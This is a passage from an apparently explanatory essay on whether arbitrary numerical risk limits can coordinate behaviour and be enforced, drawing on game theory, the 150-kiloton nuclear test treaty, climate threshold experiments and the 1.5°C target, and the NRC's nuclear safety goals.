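*Expressive Law and Oppressive Norms* (Wax, 2000) accepts the basic theory but argues that law has less freedom to choose the rule when one side has more to gain by insisting and the same people always occupy the same role. In one of Wax's games, a clash harms the row player much more than the column player.

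| | C gives way | C insists |
|---|---|---|
| **R gives way** | 8, 5 | 5, 15 |
| **R insists** | 12, 2 | −10, −2 |

If each player thinks the other is equally likely to give way or insist, R earns 6.5 on average by giving way and 1 by insisting, while C earns 3.5 by giving way and 6.5 by insisting. Over repeated games, they will tend to move towards the outcome that favours C, whatever the law recommends.

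A rule that favours R could still hold, because C earns 2 by giving way to an insistent R and −2 by clashing. But this rule is harder to establish than the opposite one. The payoffs imply that R should insist only if the chance of C giving way is above 79 percent, and that C should give way only if the chance of R insisting is above 71 percent. For the opposite rule, R needs only 21 percent confidence that C will insist, and C needs only 29 percent confidence that R will give way.

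McAdams and Nadler's experiments don't settle the matter, because their games had the same payoffs for both players. In their spinner game, 50 percent confidence was enough for either outcome. Even their most effective message, which 76 percent of players followed, might not have been enough to make R insist. Whoever announces a limit can therefore choose fairly freely between two options when having no agreement would hurt both operators equally, but has much less freedom if one operator could comfortably carry on without a deal.

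### Does the free variable defeat the number?

The free-variable objection describes fairly well the period before anyone has adopted a number. In *Law, Coercion, and Expression*, a review of later books by McAdams and the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, Rasmusen (2015) notes that players try to make their own version of a law the focal point. They may seek control of the first draft, make announcements to the media, or confidently declare that they have won.

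But a contest over which number to adopt can end, and after that, a company that would prefer a cap twice as high can't change what others expect just by quoting a different figure. Everyone could see that the spinner's results were arbitrary, and half the players had a motive to ignore each one, but players still followed them more often than chance would predict.

Retelling is also less of a problem for a number than the forum post suggests, because someone who hears the wrong figure can look up the right one in a published text. The text keeps the number consistent, as obviousness does for a slogan.

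The alternatives in *Schelling points in the AGI policy space* also have free variables. "Shut it all down" leaves people to decide which systems count as smarter than human. Under the post's preferred policy, "Only One Org", a single organisation would do all AGI research, and governments would be expected to ban everyone else from training models above a certain compute threshold. Companies could lobby over that threshold as they could over any other.

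Most of the controlled studies gave players two or three options, so they provide incomplete evidence about risk limits, which can take any value on a scale. The mediator's $11 and the white line suggest that a signal can also pick out one point among many, but the $11 example comes from an informal puzzle and the white line from everyday observation.

Rasmusen also expects Schauer to object that law adds little, because customs and industry associations would have coordinated people anyway. Rasmusen replies that governments are large, loud and respected enough that people expect others to listen to them. Either way, the objection supports the case for arbitrary numbers, because it implies that customs and industry associations can make one focal too.

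### Why a signal cannot stop profitable cheating

A signal works by changing what each player expects the other to do. In the prisoner's dilemma described at the beginning, each operator does better by crossing the limit, whatever it expects the other to do. Even if a spinner, a treaty or an unenforced law convinced A that B would comply, A would still want to cross. In the game's only correlated equilibrium, both operators always cross.

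McAdams accepts that law needs sanctions in such cases, and that even driving includes some. Drivers occasionally cross briefly to the wrong side of the road to get a good parking space. They take this risk too often because other people bear part of the danger, as other people also do when an operator crosses a risk limit. Rasmusen points out that a government can sometimes introduce a rule with penalties and drop the penalties once people expect each other to comply. This works only if complying is then in each person's own interest.

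A shared number is still useful in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Players can benefit from cooperating, because cheating today may lead others to stop cooperating tomorrow. But they first need to agree on what counts as cheating. McAdams and Nadler give the example of people who fish in the same bay and want to prevent overfishing. They could limit licences, the size of each catch or the number of fishing days. Until they pick one, nobody can tell a cheat from a neighbour who is following a different rule.

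Medieval Iceland had courts but no police to enforce their judgments, so the winner's relatives had to do it. According to the historian William Miller, whose account McAdams draws on, a judgment made it easier for the winner to rally allies and for the loser's potential allies to stay out of the fight. Operators or states could likewise use a risk limit to decide when to act together against one that breaches it. They would still have to notice the breach and be willing to accept the burden of responding.

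## What makes a limit credible when crossing it pays?

Once A and B share a numerical limit, they know what counts as cheating, but in a prisoner's dilemma each still gains by cheating. An outside enforcer can change that by penalising breaches. Without one, the operators can stop cooperating with whoever crosses the limit.

### Two conditions for compliance

Let g be what an operator gains by crossing the limit, q the probability that an enforcer detects the breach, and F the penalty. Crossing does not pay if

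q × F ≥ g

If skipping the safety work saves $10 million a year and inspectors catch one breach in five, the penalty has to be at least $50 million. A company worth only $40 million can't pay that, so the inspectors would have to catch at least one breach in four.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, A gains 1 by crossing if B complies (4 against 3) and 2 if B crosses too (2 against 0). An expected penalty above 2 therefore makes compliance the better choice whatever B does. With an expected penalty of 1.5, A does better to comply if B complies (3 against 2.5) but to cross if B crosses (0.5 against 0). This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game with two equilibria, so a treaty or announcement that could not stop cheating before can now help the operators reach the better equilibrium, in which both comply.

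States often have no enforcer above them and have to rely on what they would lose in future. Suppose A and B deal with each other every year, and each stops cooperating for good once the other crosses the limit. Let v be how much better off an operator is in a year with cooperation than in a year without it, and let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight it gives next year compared with this one. An operator who crosses gains g now and loses v in every later year. Those losses are worth dv + d²v + d³v and so on, which adds up to d/(1 − d) × v. Crossing does not pay if

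g ≤ d/(1 − d) × v

With g = 6 and v = 2, d/(1 − d) must be at least 3, so d must be at least 0.75. In general, d must be at least g/(g + v).

The weight d depends on both the operator's patience and the chance that the relationship continues. If an operator values next year's money at 95 percent of this year's, and sees a 20 percent chance that the relationship ends in between, d is 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.76, just above the required 0.75. If that chance is 25 percent, d falls to 0.71 and the operator crosses the limit. If the other side notices only half of all breaches, the expected loss from crossing halves and the required d rises to about 0.86.

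### Many limits satisfy the conditions

Neither condition determines a specific number. In a hypothetical example, operators A and B each run a plant that, without an agreement, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident each year. An accident at either plant would cost both operators $10 billion each, so each plant's risk costs each operator an expected $10 million a year. Cutting a plant's risk to 1 in 10,000 costs its operator $11 million a year, and each further tenfold cut adds $4 million a year.

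An operator that makes the first cut alone pays $11 million and saves itself $9 million, so it would be $2 million better off without the cut. If both operators make the cut, each pays $11 million and saves $18 million, for a net gain of $7 million. The table shows the same calculation for stricter limits, in millions of dollars a year.

| Shared limit | Cost of complying | Gain from crossing (g) | Value of cooperation (v) | Smallest d that works |
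|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 11 | 2.0 | 7.0 | 0.22 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 15 | 5.1 | 4.8 | 0.52 |
| 1 in a million | 19 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| 1 in 10 million | 23 | 13.0 | −3.0 | None |

If d is 0.8 and costs rise smoothly, every limit from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 550,000 can hold. That range includes A's number, B's number and odd choices such as 1 in 37,000. This is an example of the folk theorem in game theory. If players are patient enough, nearly any outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone can be an equilibrium.

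Very strict limits fall outside the range. Tightening the limit from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million nearly doubles the temptation to cross it. It also cuts the value of cooperation by about four fifths, because each operator pays another $4 million a year to reduce a risk that was already small. At 1 in 10 million, both operators would rather have no agreement. A looser limit can therefore leave everyone safer if operators would keep it but break a stricter one.

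Two identical operators would favour the same limit, which in this example is close to 1 in 10,000. But A's plant is older and its costs are higher, so A and B would favour different points in the range and would still have to bargain. People living near the plants, whose losses the example leaves out, might want a stricter limit than either operator.

### When an honest operator looks guilty

Both conditions are harder to meet if the enforcer can't measure risk accurately. Suppose the estimates follow a lognormal distribution whose median is the true risk and whose 95th percentile is three times the median. Their logarithms then follow a bell curve, so an estimate of twice the true risk is as likely as an estimate of half. The standard deviation of the natural logarithm is (ln 3)/1.645, or about 0.67, which gives the following results.

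| True risk | Chance that the estimate exceeds the limit |
|---|---|
| One tenth of the limit | 0.03% |
| One fifth of the limit | 0.8% |
| Half the limit | 15% |
| At the limit | 50% |
| Twice the limit | 85% |
| Three times the limit | 95% |

An operator exactly at the limit fails the check half the time, so a prudent one keeps a safety margin. Even at half the limit, it has about an 80 percent chance of failing at least once in ten independent yearly checks. At a fifth of the limit, the chance is about 8 percent, but in the example above, running that low costs an extra $2.8 million a year. Poor measurement thus has much the same effect as a stricter limit, and an operator may save money by paying for better estimates.

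False alarms are especially damaging if the operators have threatened to end cooperation at the first breach. If both run at half the limit, at least one fails the check in 28 percent of years, so their agreement lasts less than four years on average, even though neither has cheated.

The enforcer can keep a margin of its own by acting only on estimates above three times the limit. It then wrongly accuses an operator at the limit 5 percent of the time, but misses an operator at twice the limit 73 percent of the time.

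False alarms also weaken the deterrent, because an operator that may be penalised anyway has less reason to comply. If f is the chance that the enforcer penalises a compliant operator, the first condition becomes (q − f) × F ≥ g. An operator that moves from exactly the limit to 10 percent above it raises its chance of failing the check only from 50 to about 56 percent, so the penalty has to be about 18 times the gain to deter that move.

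These calculations assume random errors. A systematic error, which pushes every estimate in the same direction, is harder to deal with because repeating the measurement doesn't reveal it.

### The 150-kiloton limit

The United States and the Soviet Union argued over both kinds of error for more than a decade. In July 1974, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear weapon tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The treaty limited explosive yield rather than risk, but yield is also continuous, and 150 kilotons is no more natural a limit than 140.

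*The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) traces the 150-kiloton limit to bargaining within the US government. The director of the arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Before the Soviets could respond, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger raised the offer to 150, because Defense Secretary James Schlesinger had insisted on at least that. Seismic stations outside the testing country could have monitored any of the three limits. Van der Vink and Paine think the highest was probably chosen because it interfered least with US weapons programmes.

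The temptation to cross the limit was fairly weak. The limit did not take effect until 1976, so both countries had almost two years to test their next generation of large warheads. The Nixon and Ford administrations also thought that a single undetected breach would bring little military advantage, and that repeated breaches would be detected.

To check compliance, each side measured the seismic waves from the other's explosions and converted their magnitude M into a yield Y with a formula of the form

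M = A + B log Y + correction

The United States had worked out A and B mainly from its own tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the seismic energy. The colder rock beneath the Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits seismic waves well, so a Soviet test looks larger than a Nevada test of the same yield unless analysts correct for the difference. When the United States set off 80 kilotons in Alaska in 1965, the uncorrected Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons.

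Soon after the limit took effect, the US Air Force's monitoring centre began reporting Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the claims. In 1977 the centre's scientific reviewers agreed that the formula for estimating yields needed a correction, but they recommended only about half of what the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. The smaller correction reduced the chance of missing a violation but made false accusations more likely. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

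Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed the accusations on a failure to account for the geology. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress, found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests could have central estimates above 150 kilotons. The same methods put about as many American tests over the limit. Random error would produce this pattern even if both countries complied, since about half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons should read slightly high. (This study and the 1993 article are not independent, because van der Vink directed the one and co-wrote the other.)

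Officials sometimes treated measurement error as room to cheat. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might have been 300. The government then put the error at a factor of two, which means that 95 percent of measurements fall between half and twice the true yield. Van der Vink and Paine point out that, with this error, a 300-kiloton test has less than a 1 in 40 chance of reading 150 or below. If the errors were independent, five such tests would have a 97 percent chance of producing at least one reading above 300. A single reading could hardly distinguish a slight breach from a test exactly at the 150-kiloton limit, since a 165-kiloton test would read below the limit 39 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a test at the limit.

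The Soviet Union also could not easily have worked out how large a safety margin it needed to avoid accusations, because the United States kept its values for A and B secret.

As a partial remedy, the treaty required both countries to exchange the yields of past tests once they had ratified it, so that each could calibrate its formula. But the Senate delayed ratification partly because senators doubted the measurements, and the exchange that might have reduced those doubts did not take place until 1988. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the Reagan and Bush administrations exaggerated the doubts to delay a complete test ban. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, other experts objected that the treaty gave neither side a way to verify the yields the other supplied.

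President Reagan wanted a different method, which measures how fast the shock wave crushes a cable buried about ten metres from the bomb. When Soviet scientists came to Nevada in 1988 to watch a demonstration, the method reportedly put the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons. The Soviet news agency TASS reported an American "violation", adding that Soviet seismologists had measured only 140 kilotons. US officials said the test had complied, and the readings were within the method's stated error of 30 percent.

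The two governments agreed on new verification protocols in June 1990, the Senate consented to ratification in September, and the treaty entered into force in December, according to FAS. The protocols set two thresholds well below the limit. The other side could inspect on site if a test exceeded 35 kilotons, and could measure the test directly if it exceeded 50.

The Senate Intelligence Committee judged this sufficient, though not perfect. In *The Senate Intelligence Committee's Report on U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance*, Boren (1990) summarised its finding that the Soviet Union could slightly exceed 150 kilotons without the United States being certain of it, but that a large breach would require a long, costly and risky effort. Muffling a 300-kiloton explosion in an underground cavity, for example, would take years and hundreds of millions of dollars. The committee ruled out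 past major Soviet violations. It thought the record fitted either full compliance or a few slight breaches, for which it saw no clear military reason.

The 150-kiloton limit, though arbitrary, held at least approximately through 14 years and about 500 tests before ratification. But this is weak evidence that countries would keep a limit that required a large sacrifice, because both countries could do most of the testing they needed below 150 kilotons.

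### How small breaches add up

Slight breaches are more worrying if each one benefits a rival who can repeat them. *Salami Tactics* (2021) describes how a state can expand through a series of faits accomplis, each too small to provoke major retaliation. A fait accompli is a gain that one side simply takes, leaving the other to accept it or fight.

In *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, the political scientist Dan Altman (2015) collected data on all seizures of territory by fait accompli since 1918. Two-thirds targeted a grey area, such as an ambiguous border or an island awkwardly placed between two countries. This figure covers only seizures that took place, so it can't show how often a clear line deterred one. States gained territory far more often by fait accompli than by pressuring an opponent to hand it over. There have been only a few cases of repeated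 slicing since 1918, including Vietnam and Cambodia in the late 1970s.

Stating a limit as a number makes clear where it lies. In *A Redline for Iran?*, Brewer and Miller quote a US envoy's warning that the United States would not "sit idly by" if Iran's nuclear advances got "too close for comfort". Iran could only guess how close that was. A limit of 1 in 100,000 avoids that ambiguity, but measurement error makes it hard to tell whether a value close to the limit exceeds it.

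An arbitrary limit makes this problem worse. An army that used a little poison gas would plainly have broken the "no gas" rule, but an operator whose risk is 1.05 in 100,000 can ask what harm begins at exactly 1. Nobody has a good answer, because the limit could just as well have been 1.05. An enforcer can only reply that everyone agreed on this number, and that the same question would arise at 1.1.

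An unpunished breach may also encourage others. In *Group identity and peer effects in rule following*, 7,033 online participants chose a path through a Y-shaped maze. The rule was to take one path, but they had strong incentives to take the other. Participants who saw examples of others breaking the rule were more likely to break it themselves. Compliance still remained high, which suggests that many people will follow an arbitrary rule even when they would gain by breaking it, though companies that face competitors and shareholders may be less willing to do so.

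### Will anyone punish a small breach?

Suppose that an enforcer loses 5, in legal fees and cooperation, by punishing an operator, and that each small breach does the enforcer harm of 1. Each breach, taken alone, does less harm than punishing it would, but after ten breaches the enforcer has lost 10. An enforcer who foresees this should punish the first breach, provided that doing so would prevent most of the rest. Forgiving breaches also leads the operator to expect more forgiveness. War on the Rocks cites North Korea's small attacks as a classic attempt to make an alliance's commitment to retaliate "appear porous and infirm".

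The United States faced this problem with Pakistan. In a September 1984 letter, President Reagan asked Pakistan's leader, Zia-ul-Haq, to commit to enriching uranium to no more than 5 percent. Some officials in Washington regarded the limit as a "red line", according to the National Security Archive's *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985*. According to a declassified memo from the National Security Archive, the letter treated enrichment above 5 percent as seriously as other activities that the United States had said would end its security assistance. The memo recommends that the government start upholding its red lines soon. But the letter did not directly threaten to cut off aid over the 5 percent limit, as Business Recorder notes, and Zia's reply did not mention the limit.

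In 1986 press reports said that Pakistan had enriched uranium to 93.5 percent, above the 90 percent normally needed for a bomb. The United States, which wanted Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan, did not cut off aid until 1990. The limit was clear throughout, but punishing the breach would have put that help at risk, and the United States had left itself free to decide later whether to punish it.

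Precommitment means giving up some of that freedom in advance. The UC San Diego lecture notes *Credible Commitments* compare a deterrent threat to a tripwire that one side sets up before leaving the next move to its opponent. The American garrison in West Berlin was too small to defend the city, but a Soviet attack would have killed American soldiers and made it very hard for the United States to stay out. In slides for the research firm NSI (2018), Altman recommends tripwires but notes that deploying one can itself be a provocation. He also warns that a clear declaration of policy does not solve every problem.

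Operators could commit in advance by depositing money that they forfeit if they breach the limit, or by accepting licences that lapse automatically after a breach. The enforcer would then not have to decide each time whether a small breach was worth punishing. Penalties that grow with the size of the breach would also help, because an enforcer is more likely to impose a small fine for a small breach than to close the plant.

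Automatic penalties are dangerous when measurements are poor, however, because they also fall on operators who only appear to have crossed the limit. Designers could not predict yields exactly, so the test ban negotiators attached an understanding to the treaty that allowed one or two slight, unintentional breaches a year. Officials called it the "whoops" clause. Similarly, crossing the thresholds of 35 and 50 kilotons led to closer inspection rather than punishment.

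A risk limit could likewise have an automatic second check, with a penalty only if two independent estimates exceed the limit. In the earlier example, this would cut the chance of wrongly penalising an operator at half the limit from 15 percent to about 2 percent, while still catching an operator at twice the limit 72 percent of the time. The second estimate would have to come from a different method, because two estimates from the same method can share an error. Two readings from the uncorrected Nevada formula, for example, would both have wrongly shown the Soviet Union exceeding the limit.

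## What happens when nobody knows where the real danger begins?

Operators may not need an enforcer if crossing a limit brings disaster on everyone, including whoever crossed it. Economists study this possibility with the threshold public-goods game, in which each player can pay into a common pot. If the total reaches a threshold, the group avoids a loss that would otherwise fall on every player, including those who paid. The payments represent any sacrifice that reduces the danger, such as cutting emissions or doing safety work.

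Suppose ten players must contribute 100 units between them, each unit costs 1, and each player loses 20 if the total falls short. If the other nine have contributed 10 each, the tenth can contribute 10 and avoid the loss, or contribute 9, saving 1 but losing 20. Every player is in this position, so nobody gains by contributing less. It is also an equilibrium for nobody to contribute, because one player's 10 units wouldn't prevent the loss. This is a coordination game in which all the players prefer the first equilibrium. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, argues that treaties are very good at steering countries to the better equilibrium in such a game, because the threat of catastrophe then deters them from contributing less than they agreed.

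If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of width W, one more unit within that range lowers the chance of disaster by 1/W, which is worth 20/W to the player who pays for it. If the range runs from 75 to 125, W is 50, and a unit that costs 1 is worth only 0.40 to that player. A player gains by paying for a unit only if W is below 20.

The same unit protects all ten players, so it is worth 200/W to the group, which is more than it costs if W is below 200. When W is between 20 and 200, uncertainty about the threshold turns the coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma, because everyone would be better off if they all paid, but each player does better by letting the others pay.

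Uncertainty about the size of the loss does not undermine coordination in Barrett's model, because countries that care only about averages can use the average loss instead. When the threshold is uncertain, a fairly favourable case is one where it is equally likely to lie anywhere within a range. The range has a definite top, where the danger ends, and players can all aim for it if the range is narrow. If the probabilities tail off gradually, as in a bell curve, no such point exists, and coordination normally collapses.

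### Experiments with a known threshold

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues gave each member of a six-player group €40. In each of ten rounds, players chose to pay €0, €2 or €4. If the group paid less than €120 in total, its members risked losing whatever they had left, with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 percent depending on the version.

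When the risk was 90 percent, only five of ten groups reached the target. Groups did worse at the lower risks, where they had less reason to pay. A player who pays a fair share in a successful group keeps €20. In a group that pays nothing, a player keeps an average of €4 at 90 percent, €20 at 50 percent and €36 at 10 percent.

Barrett blames the failures at 90 percent on a ban on communication between players, and works out a treaty that would have solved their problem. All six agree to pay €20 each. If one withdraws, the other five pay only €84 between them. The outsider must then either pay the missing €36 or accept a 90 percent risk of losing €40, and can expect to keep €4 either way, compared with €20 inside the treaty. The threat works only if the five can commit to it before the outsider chooses.

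Communication did help in a later experiment by Tavoni and colleagues, in which the software made some players pay the maximum in the first three rounds, leaving them with less money than the others. Without communication, the richer players kept paying much less than the poorer ones. Groups avoided the loss far more often when players could announce non-binding pledges, because the richer ones could signal that they would make up the difference. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* also reports better outcomes when players could communicate, although genuine free riders ignored the messages.

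A known threshold is much less effective if the benefits of reaching it go to other people. The Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection* describes a version of the experiment in which success was rewarded by planting oak trees, whose wood would be useful to future generations. None of the 11 groups reached the €120 threshold, while seven of ten did under the most successful reward scheme.

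### Experiments with an unknown threshold

In a 2012 experiment, the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg found that players cooperated just as well when they were unsure how large the loss would be, but that cooperation collapsed when they were unsure where the threshold lay. In a second experiment, published in 2014 as *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, they varied how wide the range of possible thresholds was to find out how much uncertainty makes cooperation collapse.

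They recruited 500 students and put them in groups of ten, with ten groups in each of five versions of the game. Each student had €11 to spend on chips and another €20 they could not spend on chips. A student could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 each and ten expensive ones at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, whoever bought it. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, each member lost €15. With a threshold of 150, members of a group that met it and shared the cost equally would end with €32.50 each, compared with €16 if nobody bought any chips.

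The students played five practice rounds in changing groups. In the real game, they proposed a group target and pledged an individual contribution, neither of which was binding. They then bought their chips, and a computerised spinning wheel set the threshold if it was uncertain.

An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return, so it is worth buying only if 15/W is at least 0.95, which means W is at most 15.8. The second column of the table applies this reasoning to each version.

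| Threshold | Value to the buyer of one more expensive chip | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 if it is the last one needed | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation broke down between widths of 10 and 20, as the theory predicts. The other six groups in the 145 to 155 version still had at least a 30 percent chance of escaping the loss. At the three larger widths, every group was certain to suffer the loss except one in the widest version, which bought enough chips for a 7 percent chance of avoiding it. Yet even in that version, an expensive chip was worth €2 to the group as a whole, twice its price.

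The dividing line falls at a higher level of uncertainty when the potential loss is larger. If each player had stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the line would have been at 158, and all five versions would have been on the cooperative side. A large enough catastrophe could therefore make even a very uncertain threshold an effective deterrent. But the actor deciding whether to pay is deterred only by its own potential loss, and a company cannot lose more than it is worth, however much damage an accident does to other people.

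### Does an early warning help?

Barrett and Dannenberg's students played the real game only once. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) used ten rounds, so that players could see whether others were keeping their pledges. They also tested whether better information could help a group that had started out very uncertain.

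Their 240 participants played in groups of six, again with ten groups per version. Each player had $40 and would lose 90 percent of what remained if the group missed the threshold. In two versions, an unexpected message halfway through narrowed the range.

| What players knew about the threshold | Average total paid | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 | $101 | 42% |
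| $0 to $240, then $84 to $156 | $109 | 38% |
| $0 to $240, then $108 to $132 | $124 | 61% |

The broader warning had almost no effect. The narrower one significantly increased payments in the second half of the game. The chance of success also rose from 42 to 61 percent, but with so few groups this increase was not statistically significant.

Uncertainty did less harm here than in the one-round game. Groups facing the full range paid $101, while Hurlstone and colleagues' model implies they would have paid about $11 if players had cared only about their own expected earnings. They may have paid more because players who can watch each other over several rounds can respond to cheating, as in the repeated games between A and B.

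In practice, an accurate warning may also come too late. Hurlstone and colleagues point out that the best way to locate a threshold is to approach it, and by then it may be impossible to avoid crossing it.

### Can an agreed number replace the danger point?

If players can't find the threshold, they could agree on a number and treat it as the threshold. The groups in Hurlstone and colleagues' experiment did something like this. Every player proposed a total before rounds 1 and 6, and the average became the group's agreed target.

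After the narrower warning, groups settled on a target of about $120, the middle of the range, although this left a 50 percent chance of disaster. Paying $132, or another $2 per player, would have removed the danger, but only two of the ten groups paid that much. Where the range stayed wide, players pledged less than the target required and then paid less than they had pledged. Barrett told Climate Central that players in an earlier experiment had the equivalent of a temperature target, yet nearly every group still ended up at a level that would almost certainly be catastrophic.

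Players had little reason to meet the targets exactly because falling slightly short did little harm. In the example at the start, suppose W is 100 and the ten players agree to pay 100 units in total. A player who pays 9 instead of 10 saves 1 and adds one percentage point to the risk of losing 20, an average loss of 0.20. Under a known threshold, the same shortfall would have cost that player 20. Agreeing on a number helps the players know what to expect of each other, but it doesn't change this calculation.

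The players would have to add a penalty of at least 0.80 to make the last unit worth paying for. They have good reason to, because that unit is worth 2 to the group. Like the people who fish in the same bay, they would first need to agree on a total, but 95 or 105 would work about as well as 100.

Limits on accident risk always need such a penalty, because the danger rises smoothly and there is no threshold to discover. With better science, A and B could estimate their risks more accurately, but they would still find no natural penalty for exceeding either proposed limit.

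### The 2°C and 1.5°C limits

In 1992 governments signed a UN convention to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate, without saying where the danger began. The Kyoto Protocol also named no threshold. The 2009 Copenhagen Accord named a limit of 2°C of warming, which it attributed to "the scientific view". A year later, negotiators in Cancun were discussing 1.5°C. The 2015 Paris Agreement included both numbers, committing countries to keep warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C.

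Hurlstone and colleagues say that scientists have not identified 2°C as the point where danger begins. Scientists agree that dangerous thresholds exist but not on where they are. By one estimate, the large polar ice sheets could be destroyed at a carbon dioxide concentration somewhere between 350 and 550 parts per million. Barrett and Dannenberg use this range to illustrate their theory. Countries might do best collectively to stay at 350, but they can be expected to let the concentration pass 550 unless the loss to each country is large enough to outweigh the uncertainty.

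Some researchers describe the lower limit, 1.5°C, as a kind of threshold. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* credits the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change with establishing it as the point beyond which the effects could worsen rapidly. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP), in a summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), instead says that exceeding 1.5°C "does not mark a single uniform state of risk". Each additional fraction of a degree, and each year above the limit, makes irreversible damage more likely. Warming may well bring sudden changes, but nobody has shown that one occurs at exactly 1.5 or 2°C.

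Even a real break might be a weak deterrent if its effects came slowly. Barrett cites an estimate that losing the Greenland ice sheet would raise the sea by 2 to 7 metres over 300 to more than 1,000 years. Most of the people harmed would not have been alive to prevent the loss, much like the beneficiaries of the oak trees.

The world has now warmed by about 1.4°C, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026), and UNEP considers warming beyond 1.5°C unavoidable. In UNEP's most favourable scenario, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and has about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. The table compares the emissions cuts this scenario requires with the cuts countries have pledged, both relative to 2025.

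| | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts required | 18% | 45% |
| Cuts if countries fully carry out their pledges | 5–8% | 11–15% |

Emissions in 2025 were equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about the same as in 2024. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) gives UNEP's projections of warming by 2100: 2.8°C under current policies, 2.6°C if countries fully deliver their pledges, and 2.1°C if they also meet their additional net-zero targets. Warming would therefore exceed both the 1.5°C and 2°C limits even if governments did everything they have promised.

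The benchmark has also moved. Under UNEP's previous scenario for 1.5°C, which assumed that deep cuts began in 2020, the pledges for 2035 would fall short by 25 billion tonnes. The new scenario assumes that cuts began in 2025 and allows a larger temporary overshoot, which reduces the shortfall to 16 billion tonnes. UNEP still considers it consistent with the Paris Agreement. Governments could not reinterpret a known physical threshold in this way, because crossing it even temporarily would bring the disaster.

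Negotiators have nevertheless kept using the number. At the COP31 climate summit in November 2026, the final draft of the main agreement reaffirmed the 1.5°C goal while acknowledging that warming would probably exceed it, according to Down To Earth's *COP31 ends with no major deal*. Countries rejected the draft, but they disagreed mainly over fossil fuels and carbon capture. A limit can evidently remain a focal point after people stop expecting it to be met.

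These failures don't prove that the limits were useless, since nobody knows what countries would have emitted without them. Hurlstone and colleagues cite another experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg in which players facing an uncertain threshold cooperated more than players facing none. UNEP also sees evidence that climate policies have reduced emissions. But the 2026 figure of 2.6°C is higher than the 2.3 to 2.5°C that UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projected if countries fulfilled their pledges. NDTV attributes the increase to the United States' withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and upward revisions of past emissions.

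A temperature limit is especially hard to enforce because it applies to the whole world and doesn't set how much each country must cut its emissions. Under the Paris Agreement, countries choose their own pledges. When warming passes 1.5°C, no single country will have broken the limit, so there will be no obvious country to penalise.

Members of the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, enforced it by restricting trade in the controlled substances with non-members, rather than relying on natural consequences. This gave each country a reason to join once enough others had. Barrett argues that these restrictions turned a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. Hurlstone and colleagues suggest that countries could do the same for the climate by imposing tariffs on those that fail to cut their emissions.

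## Where do the risk numbers in nuclear power come from?

Nuclear regulators had to choose their risk numbers because there is no level of accident risk at which a reactor suddenly becomes dangerous. They compared reactors with risks people already lived with, looked at what existing plants could achieve, and rounded the results.

For decades the United States had no numerical safety goal for nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 led regulators to require "adequate protection" of the public, but Congress did not define the term. Nobody had a method for estimating a power reactor's overall risk until the government's *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, two official inquiries urged the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to explain its safety objectives. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* reports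 that the agency's five-member Commission proposed numerical goals in 1982, began a two-year trial of them in 1983 and adopted the final version in August 1986.

### From 0.1 percent to 5 in 10 million

The 1986 policy begins with the principle that people should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health" from a nuclear plant. Two numerical objectives make this measurable. The first is the 0.1 percent limit on the risk of prompt death, which applies to an average person within a mile of the plant. The second is that, for people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 percent of their cancer risk from all other causes.

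The yearly figures follow from the death rates. About 5 in 10,000 people die in accidents each year, and about 2 in 1,000 die of cancer.

- Prompt death: 0.001 × 5 in 10,000 = 5 in 10 million
- Cancer death: 0.001 × 2 in 1,000 = 2 in a million

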